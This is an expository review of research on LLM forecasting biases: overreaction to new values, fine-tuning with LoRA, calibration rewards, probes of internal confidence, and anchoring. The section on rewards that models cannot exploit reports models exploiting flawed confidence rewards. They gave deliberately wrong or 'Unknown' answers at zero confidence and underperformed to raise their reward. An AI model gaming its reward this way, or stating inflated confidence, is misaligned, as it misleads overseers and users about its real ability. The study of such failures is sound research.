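### Measuring overreaction with revisions

Gao and colleagues measure overreaction in a different way. In this task every value gets two forecasts, one made two steps ahead and one made a step later, after another value has appeared. The revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one. The error is the actual value minus the later forecast. The researchers then fit the line

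error = a + b × revision.

If a forecaster uses new information correctly, the revision does not predict the error that follows, and b is 0. A negative b means overreaction. With b = −0.4, for example, an extra ten points of upward revision goes with an outcome four points lower relative to the forecast. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) traces the strategy of predicting errors from revisions to a 2015 paper by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko. Researchers often apply it to surveys of professional forecasters because they can use it without knowing the true process.

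### Training on computed forecasts

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the past 40 values as text and asked how much the series would change over the next two steps. They asked for changes because people who look at a graph also start from the last value. This wording may have encouraged overreaction. At ρ = 0, for example, the rational answer after a value of 50 is a change of −50, so a model that cautiously answers −20 has overreacted by 30 points.

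Before training the model, they tried two prompts. One told it that it was a sophisticated rational investor. The other described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. These are the values of b:

| ρ | Original model | "Rational investor" prompt | Warning about the bias | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
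| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Like people, the original model overreacted most at ρ = 0, where past values have no bearing on future ones. The first prompt did not help. The warning helped considerably at high persistence but barely at ρ = 0.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias is in the model's parameters and that prompting cannot correct it, but their evidence is weak. They also cite Chen and colleagues, whose claim about prompts rests on adding a single sentence, "You are a sophisticated Hedge Fund investor". None of these prompts gives the model a method. A model that can write and run code could estimate ρ from the 40 values.

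They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small number of new ones. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers called weight matrices. A layer with weight matrix W turns its input x into Wx. LoRA adds two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while thin matrices of width 8 add only 80,000. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before.

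The training set had about 30,000 examples, from 128 random series for each value of ρ. The target answers were the rational forecasts, not the values that came next in the series. Gao and colleagues stopped training when forecasts for a separate validation set no longer improved, then tested the model on new series. None of the six coefficients was now statistically distinguishable from zero, although all six were still slightly negative.

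### A coefficient near zero and a forecast that is off

The paper also reports the average and standard deviation of the forecasts, which can be compared with those of rational forecasts. If ρ is below 1, rational forecasts should average about zero, and the equation of the process gives their standard deviation as 20ρ/√(1 − ρ²) one step ahead and ρ times that two steps ahead.

| ρ | One step: rational spread | Original | Trained | Two steps: rational spread | Original | Trained | Two steps: trained average |
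|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 | 3.1 |

The training worked very well for forecasts one step ahead. They average almost exactly zero, and their spread is close to the rational spread at every level of persistence. The remaining spread of 4.0 at ρ = 0 is reasonable because an estimate of ρ from 40 values is typically off by about 0.16, which alone would move a forecast by about 3 points.

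At ρ = 0, where the right forecast is always 0, the trained model's two-step forecasts are clearly too high on average. Their mean is 6.0, up from 3.0 before training, and half of them are above 10. The forecasts did improve overall, as their typical distance from 0 fell from about 21 to 13.5. The cause of the higher mean is unclear, since the one-step forecasts came from the same training and have no such offset.

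The coefficient b cannot be used to detect this offset. If a forecaster adds six points to every two-step forecast, every revision falls by six points, which changes the constant a but not b.

At ρ = 0, b is also a poor measure of how much the model overreacts. The outcome is then unrelated to either forecast. If the two forecasts are also unrelated to each other, the formula for b reduces to

b = −V₁ / (V₁ + V₂),

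where V₁ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the one-step forecasts and V₂ that of the two-step forecasts. The original model's spreads of 18.9 and 21.2 give −0.44, close to the reported −0.456. The trained model's 4.0 and 12.1 give −0.10, close to the reported −0.073. So b came near zero partly because the two-step forecasts still varied so much. If training had made them perfect, V₂ would be 0 and b would be −1, the sign of extreme overreaction, although the forecasts would be better.

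Afrouzi and colleagues had warned that b depends on the earlier forecast, that random noise in the later forecast can make b negative, and that b becomes very imprecise at low persistence when forecasts are nearly rational. They prefer the implied persistence, which Gao and colleagues do not report.

Forecasts can therefore lose a measured bias without becoming rational. b is zero if errors are unrelated to revisions, but a rational forecast's errors must also average zero and be unrelated to everything else the forecaster knew. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts came close to meeting this standard at one step ahead but fell well short at two. The test series were new but came from the same six processes as the training series, so the experiment also does not show how the model would handle, for example, a series that fluctuates around 100 or has a different amount of noise.

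### Training on realised returns

In the second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the past twelve months of returns for a share in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. They left out names and dates so that the model could not recall what had happened.

No formula gives the rational forecast for a share, so the training target was the return that followed. A single return is mostly noise, but a model can learn what to expect from many of them, as it can from yes/no outcomes. The training data ran from 2001 to 2011, data from 2012 to 2015 was used to decide when to stop training, and the test covered 51,724 forecasts from 2016 to 2024.

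The researchers measured extrapolation by the weight of each past return in the model's forecasts. A weight of 0.394 on last month's return means that if one share gained ten percentage points more than another last month, the model's forecast for the first share is 3.9 points higher, other things being equal. The same calculation for actual returns shows how much weight last month's return should have had.

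| Measure | Actual returns or rational value | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on last month's return | −0.048 | 0.394 | −0.120 |
| Weight on the month before | −0.020 | 0.111 | −0.062 |
| Rise in actual return per unit of forecast | 1 | −0.074 | 0.136 |
| Average monthly return or forecast | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

The "rational investor" prompt raised the weight on last month's return to 0.430, and the warning lowered it to 0.234. Training changed the weight much more, turning strong trend-chasing into forecasts that recent winners will do slightly worse.

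Gao and colleagues write that this corrects the bias, but the correction overshoots. A share that had gained ten points more than another actually went on to earn about 0.5 points less, while the trained model forecast 1.2 points less. The actual weight of −0.048 is uncertain, with a 95% range from about −0.10 to zero, but the trained model's weight of −0.120 is outside that range. Returns may have reversed more strongly between 2001 and 2011, in which case the model learned a real pattern that later weakened. The trained weight is still much closer to the actual one than 0.394 was.

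The third row of the table is a broader test, because it covers everything that goes into the forecast. If forecasts are rational, a share whose forecast is one point higher than another's should on average earn one point more. With the trained model's forecasts, such a share earned 0.14 points more. The model slightly distinguishes better shares from worse ones, but it exaggerates the differences about sevenfold.

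The average forecast got worse after training. The original model's average was correct at 1.1% a month (about 14% a year), but the trained model's was 2.9% a month (about 41% a year). Even with no trend-chasing left, an adviser who used these forecasts to decide how much of a client's savings to put into shares would badly misjudge the amount. The regression for the weights cannot detect the error in the average, because it compares shares only within the same month.

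### The case for the method

The method still has much in its favour. Training cost a few hundred dollars. The test began four years after the training data ended and covered nine years, including the pandemic crash of 2020, whereas most models trained on outcomes have been tested only on the months right after their training data. The relation between forecasts and returns also changed from negative to positive, so an investor who favoured the shares that the original model rated highly would have done slightly worse than average, while one who followed the trained model would have done slightly better.

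The evidence for the change of sign is weaker than it looks, because the calculation measures each share against its own average over the whole test period, which no investor could have known in advance. Months above a company's average must be balanced by months below it, so returns look slightly more prone to reverse than they are, which favours a model that expects reversals. When Gao and colleagues removed this adjustment for the two prompted versions, the negative relation shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They report no such check for the trained model. Neither experiment tests their claim that LoRA preserves the model's other abilities.

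### Why the average forecast may have risen

The average forecast may be too high because the researchers had the model write the most probable next piece of text at every step. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) explains that this procedure is a way to find the most likely answer, whereas the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of all possible answers. Suppose a model has learned that a share has a 55% chance of a gain, averaging 6%, and a 45% chance of a loss, averaging 5%. The mean is a gain of about 1%. A model that always writes the more likely sign will forecast a gain every time, so its average forecast can be much too high.

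The training method may add to the problem. *TRACT* (2025) notes that the usual fine-tuning loss is poorly suited to numerical errors. The loss ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one, so if the label is 2%, an answer of 3% can be penalised as heavily as one of 9%.

Sampling many forecasts for each share and averaging them would test the first explanation. Averaging would help only if the model had learned the right range of returns because, as *RELISH* (2026) observes, it reduces random variation in a model's numbers but doesn't correct systematic errors in their size.

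A developer could also correct the finished forecasts with simple arithmetic, by shrinking the differences between shares and lowering the average. The developer could estimate the size of both adjustments from data for 2012 to 2015. If those years resembled the test years, the corrected forecasts would typically differ from one another by only about 0.3 percentage points a month, because the next return is very hard to predict from past returns alone.

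## Overconfidence and rewards for stated confidence

A forecast that a share will return 2.9% doesn't show how confident the model is. Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, but these percentages are often far too high. If developers have an answer key, they can train the model's stated confidence using the same scoring rules they use for forecasts of events.

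### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in 2008 that researchers were using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Suppose a student gets 12 of 20 questions right on a geography test. If she thinks she got 16 right, she overestimates her accuracy. If she thinks she did better than most of her class but didn't, she ranks herself too high. And if she estimates the lengths of various rivers as ranges, and is 90% sure of each range, but only half of them contain the true length, her ranges are too narrow.

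These errors don't always occur together. On a very hard test, a student can overestimate her own score and still believe the rest of the class did better.

The language model experiments below measure only the first error. A model with well-calibrated confidence in its answers can still give ranges that are too narrow. Ranking oneself too high matters mainly for the debate about whether overconfidence is irrational.

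### Why right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular test sets they examined score answers this way.

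They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers told the models how they would score errors and abstentions. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means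 that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models did not have to state their confidence, so the result could also partly reflect a failure to follow the scoring rule.

Scoring affects which models developers prefer. On this test set, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy alone would place o4-mini higher.

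### How post-training affected confidence

The best-known early evidence comes from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the letters A to D were well calibrated, and OpenAI's reinforcement learning made them less so. One possible cause is that human raters prefer confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says this preference carries over into the reward learned from their ratings.

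GPT-4's letter probabilities are not the same as confidence stated in words, and the newer evidence on stated confidence looks different. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three open models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured calibration error (here the average gap, not the squared one) on mathematics and on other subjects:

| Model | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
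|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0.54 | 44% | 0.49 |
| Same, trained on correctness | 57% | 0.40 | 48% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 0.42 | 51% | 0.34 |
| Same, trained on correctness | 67% | 0.32 | 47% | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 33% | 0.63 | 46% | 0.44 |
| Same, trained on correctness | 59% | 0.35 | 40% | 0.53 |

The models were already badly overconfident before this training. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence on mathematics was about 95% before training and 97% after, so its calibration error fell because it got more answers right. On other subjects, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 85% to 95% while its accuracy fell.

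### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence counts. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer earns −0.64 with 80% confidence and −0.01 with 10%.

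If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast. The expected reward is therefore

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

The best confidence to state is q = p, the probability that the answer is right, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

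The correctness term is essential. Without it, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong:

| Chance of being right | Best expected reward, correctness minus Brier penalty | Best expected reward, Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −0.21 |
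| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 |

With the Brier penalty alone, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it gives its best answer and states 70% confidence, but nothing if it writes nonsense and states 0% confidence. The score is strictly proper, but it rewards accurate confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and the model can choose an answer it knows is wrong. Forecasts of outside events don't have this problem, because the forecaster can't choose the event.

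Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained copies on correctness alone, and then a second model to judge how likely those copies' answers were to be right:

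| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other test sets | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, five other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

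The first three columns of results are for models trained on HotpotQA and the last two are for models trained on mathematics. The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, the error fell by about half but stayed large.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty was not enough. On HotpotQA, the same instructions lowered the error of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped this reasoning.

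The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness-only model. Most of this improvement came from lowering confidence across the board, since always stating 62%, the trained model's overall accuracy, would have scored 0.235. The model also learned, to some extent, to tell good answers from bad ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the correctness-only model. On mathematics, the second model did this better, at 78% against 67%.

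Training also made the model's stated confidence more coherent, although the reward scores each answer separately. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but still too high on unfamiliar tasks.

### Rewards that a model cannot exploit

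Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards make deliberate errors pointless. They let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three properties:

- f never falls as c rises, and g never rises.
- The expected reward is highest when c equals the probability of being right.
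- The best expected reward never falls as that probability rises.

They prove that a reward has all three exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0.

The first part makes honesty optimal. Stating a slightly higher confidence gains a little if the answer is right and loses a little if it is wrong, and the expected gain and loss must balance when c is the true probability. The second part removes the incentive to be wrong. It requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, the same holds at every confidence level.

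Damani and colleagues' reward gives a model no reason to prefer a wrong answer at zero confidence, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 there. The Brier penalty alone does, because a right answer earns −1 at zero confidence and a wrong one earns 0. Doubling the penalty in Damani and colleagues' reward creates the same problem, as a right answer then earns 1 − 2 = −1. If p is the model's chance of being right, its best expected reward for a real attempt becomes p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so on such questions the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong with zero confidence, which earns 0.

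Tan and colleagues also show that these rewards are closely related to the quiz with penalties. Suppose a quizmaster draws the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds come up more often, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. Averaged over the thresholds, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong answer scores −c², which is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward.

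The experiments confirmed that models can find the loophole. Here is the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions from HotpotQA with two sources removed at random, and on the easier part of a set of mathematics problems called DeepMath:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
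| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it would give up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These answers weren't necessarily honest, since the same model could answer a fifth of the hard questions correctly with the right reward.

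According to the theory, a model trained with the doubled penalty should keep answering questions it has a good chance of getting right, but on DeepMath it stopped answering any of them. On a third set of problems, BigMath, the same reward did almost no harm. Whether a model exploits a flawed reward therefore also depends on how training happens to go, so a trial run without problems does not show that the reward is safe.

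### Rewards that lean one way

All rewards that meet the strict version of these conditions have the same best answer, but they differ in how much they charge for missing it. Suppose the chance of being right is 70%. The table shows the expected loss from stating 50% or 90% under three of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested:

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
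| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid": c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | 0.047 | 0.130 |

With unlimited training, the model would state 70% under each of these rewards, so the difference between them would not matter. Real training is limited, and the errors that remain tend to be the ones the reward penalises less. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B with rewards from across this range. They did not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can itself cause overconfidence. Models trained with rewards nearer the first row were generally more overconfident than those trained with rewards nearer the last. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format.

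A developer could use this to counteract a known tendency, or to reflect that a confident error is worse for a doctor than an unnecessary second check. One drawback of the hybrid is that the Qwen2.5 model trained with it got only 33% of the easier DeepMath problems right, although the reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

### Later methods

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward starts from Damani and colleagues' formula. It then subtracts a penalty for a gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, and a penalty for confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong. Trained on the same mathematics problems as before, the three models had these calibration errors:

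| Model | Damani and colleagues' reward, maths | RL-ARC, maths | Damani and colleagues' reward, other subjects | RL-ARC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

RL-ARC was also slightly more accurate in every case. Lee and Lee credit the attention to reasoning, but their formula suggests a simpler explanation. With the extra penalties, a model no longer earns the most reward by stating its honest confidence in the answer. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 40%. RL-ARC therefore pushes confidence down, which helps as long as models are overconfident but could make them underconfident if training went further.

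*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several answers, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, the model assigns 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis. This suits questions where a single answer would hide the alternatives. On a test of medical diagnosis, the model's three answers included 77% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 65% for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

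### Internal and stated confidence

A model's internal state may contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. In Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model, stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers were higher for the right answer than for the wrong one 72% of the time. These probabilities were still far too high on average, with a calibration error of 0.36.

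Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to estimate from a model's internal state whether its forecast would turn out right. They did not change the models themselves. On questions about future events, the probes were much better calibrated than the stated confidence:

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Right answer ranked higher, stated | Right answer ranked higher, probe |
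|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

The calibration errors alone do not show that the models' internal states contain more information than their stated confidence. The probes were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while the stated confidence was not corrected using outcomes. When Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A table that replaced each stated confidence with the observed accuracy, such as 93% with 70%, would fix much of the error without looking inside the model. On mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of a Qwen3-8B model already trained for calibration. Its calibration error was then 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

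The ranking columns are better evidence, because such a correction cannot improve the ranking. The probe did not improve the ranking for Eternis-Forecaster. It clearly did for GLM-4.5-Air, even after the researchers removed runs where the reasoning had already revealed the model's probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer certain after a similar check. So some models have information about their own reliability that their stated confidence leaves out, and training with a Brier penalty might teach them to include it. For others, the problem is mostly the scale of their stated confidence.

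### When overconfidence is not irrational

Some economists and philosophers object to treating a gap between confidence and accuracy as an error, as the discussion so far has done, because rational people can show such a gap too. Benoît and Dubra (2011) make this argument in *Apparent Overconfidence* about people who rank themselves above average.

For example, suppose half of all new drivers are good and never cause an accident in their first year, while the other half are bad and 40% of them cause one. After a year, all of the good drivers and 60% of the bad ones have a clean record, which is 80% of all drivers. By Bayes' rule, each driver with a clean record has a 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% chance of being good. So 80% of drivers correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half.

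If everyone uses Bayes' rule with the right base rate, the drivers' probabilities of being in the better half must average 50%, as they do here (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). If 80% of drivers were each 90% sure of being in the better half, the average would be at least 72%, and they could not all be rational. Counting how many people rank themselves above average therefore proves little, but asking how sure they are can reveal a real bias. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2009) reports an experiment whose results were compatible with perfect rationality. In two later experiments with easy quizzes, reported under the same main title (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013), people ranked themselves higher than a rational population could.

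In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst extends the argument to confidence in one's answers. He shows that even perfect judges look overconfident on tests that turn out hard.

He imagines a woman who can read the bias of a coin from its markings. Each coin has a chance of between 50 and 100% of landing the way she predicts, and she states this chance exactly. Over many tests, her average confidence is 75%, and 75% of her predictions come true. But in simulated tests where only 60% came true, her average confidence was 72.7%. Some of these tests had more unpredictable coins than usual, which lowered her confidence, but in others she was unlucky, which she couldn't foresee. On tests where 90% came true, her confidence averaged 77%, so she looked underconfident.

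Dorst then asked 200 Americans which of two large cities had more people. On pairs that fewer than 75% of them got right, their average confidence was 75% and their accuracy was 45%. On the easier pairs, they were 85% confident and 92% accurate. A perfect judge would also show part of this pattern, because Dorst sorted the pairs by how people had answered. But the participants' accuracy rose less with their confidence than a perfect judge's would. Dorst concludes that, if his model of the test is right, they fell substantially short of perfect rationality, though by less than their calibration suggests.

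The same reply applies even more strongly to language models. The woman with the coins lowers her confidence when she sees an unpredictable coin. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence for almost every answer, even though many of its questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. These gaps were visible in the prompt, so bad luck or a tricky test cannot explain the model's confidence.

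### Choosing the training questions

A developer needs a model's confidence to be right for the questions users ask, and whether its overconfidence is irrational matters less. Dorst considers calibration a good guide to improving future judgements, but his argument shows that the choice of training questions can leave a model with the wrong level of confidence.

Filtering out easy questions before training can teach a model to understate its confidence. Suppose a model is equally sure of 100 answers and gets 80 right. A developer drops 50 of the questions it got right because they seem too easy to learn from. The model got 30 of the remaining 50 right, so training on those with a Brier penalty teaches it to state 60% confidence, although 80% is correct for questions of this kind. Developers have a reason to filter this way, because when all of a model's answers to a question are right, a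 reward for correctness alone scores them all the same, and subtracting the group average leaves nothing to learn from.

Dorst's hard city pairs would make even worse training data. Each pair has two possible answers and accuracy is 45%, so a model would get the most reward by switching to the city that seems smaller. This would improve its accuracy on those pairs but make it wrong on most others.

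A developer can avoid this by drawing questions at random from those that users are likely to ask and keeping the easy ones. If the training needs harder questions, their difficulty should come from something the model can detect. Removing paragraphs from HotpotQA works because the model can learn to state lower confidence when evidence is missing and higher confidence when it is present.

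## Anchoring and when a given number should count

A model that is unsure of an answer should consider estimates from people who may know better, and these often appear in the prompt as numbers. Anchoring on such an estimate may be good judgement. Other numbers in the prompt have nothing to do with the question, and anchoring on them is an error.

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

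Psychologists measure the effect with the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after high number − median estimate after low number) / (high number − low number).

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the numbers had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the numbers did. Calculating the index doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for people as 0.4 to 0.6.

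The wheel-of-fortune experiment probably appears many times in language models' training data. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) therefore also used alternative questions and numbers. It found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, though the effects varied a lot in size.

### How much weight a number deserves

The wheel's number should get no weight, so the right index is 0. A number from an informed source should get some weight, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much if we know how far off the source and the model usually are.

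Suppose a model has to estimate how many books a town library holds. It guesses 30,000 from the size of the town, and such guesses are typically off by 10,000. The prompt then mentions the number 45,000. If the two errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero, the best estimate is a weighted average. Each number counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared typical error (its variance). The weight on the number in the prompt is then

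w = (model's error)² / ((model's error)² + (source's error)²),

and the new estimate is (1 − w) × 30,000 + w × 45,000.

| Source of the 45,000 | Model's typical error | Source's typical error | Right weight | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 10,000 | unrelated to the answer | 0 | 30,000 |
| Passer-by | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.20 | 33,000 |
| Librarian | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.80 | 42,000 |
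| Librarian, better-informed model | 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.14 | 32,100 |

The right weight is also the right anchoring index. If the librarian had said 15,000 instead of 45,000, the estimate in the third row would have been 18,000 instead of 42,000, which gives an index of 24,000 / 30,000 = 0.8. An index of 0.36 is much too low when the number comes from this librarian, though it would be much too high if the number came from a wheel. The index measures how much a model's estimate moved, so researchers have to compare it with the right weight to tell whether the estimate moved too much.

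The last two rows connect anchoring with overconfidence. A model that believes its guesses are off by 2,000 when they are off by 10,000 will give the librarian a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.80. Models seem to do something like this. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Owusu and Feldman in which confidently wrong models resisted anchors, while unsure models remained susceptible even when accurate.

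Often nobody says where a number comes from. If a friend asks whether the library has more or fewer than 45,000 books, she probably chose 45,000 because it seemed plausible to her, so the number carries a little information. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this by spinning the wheel in front of the participants, so the number appeared random. Many tests of language models put the number in the question without saying how it was chosen.

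### When it pays to stop early

In *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018), Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues defend even some anchoring on irrelevant numbers. In their account, a person starts at the anchor and moves towards a better estimate in small mental steps. Each step takes time, and later steps improve the estimate less than earlier ones. At some point, another step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time it takes.

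For example, suppose an anchor is 40 points from the best estimate, each step halves the remaining distance, and a step costs as much as 3 points of error:

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

The best choice is to stop after three steps, with the estimate still 5 points too close to the anchor. On this "resource-rational" account, the remaining bias is a reasonable tradeoff for saving time. The account also implies that people should adjust further when accuracy matters more. This fits poorly with the original experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

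It is doubtful whether the argument carries over to language models. A model that answers immediately with a number does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so it has no steps to cut short. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can stop earlier or later, and each word costs their developers money. If stopping early caused their anchoring, longer reasoning should reduce it.

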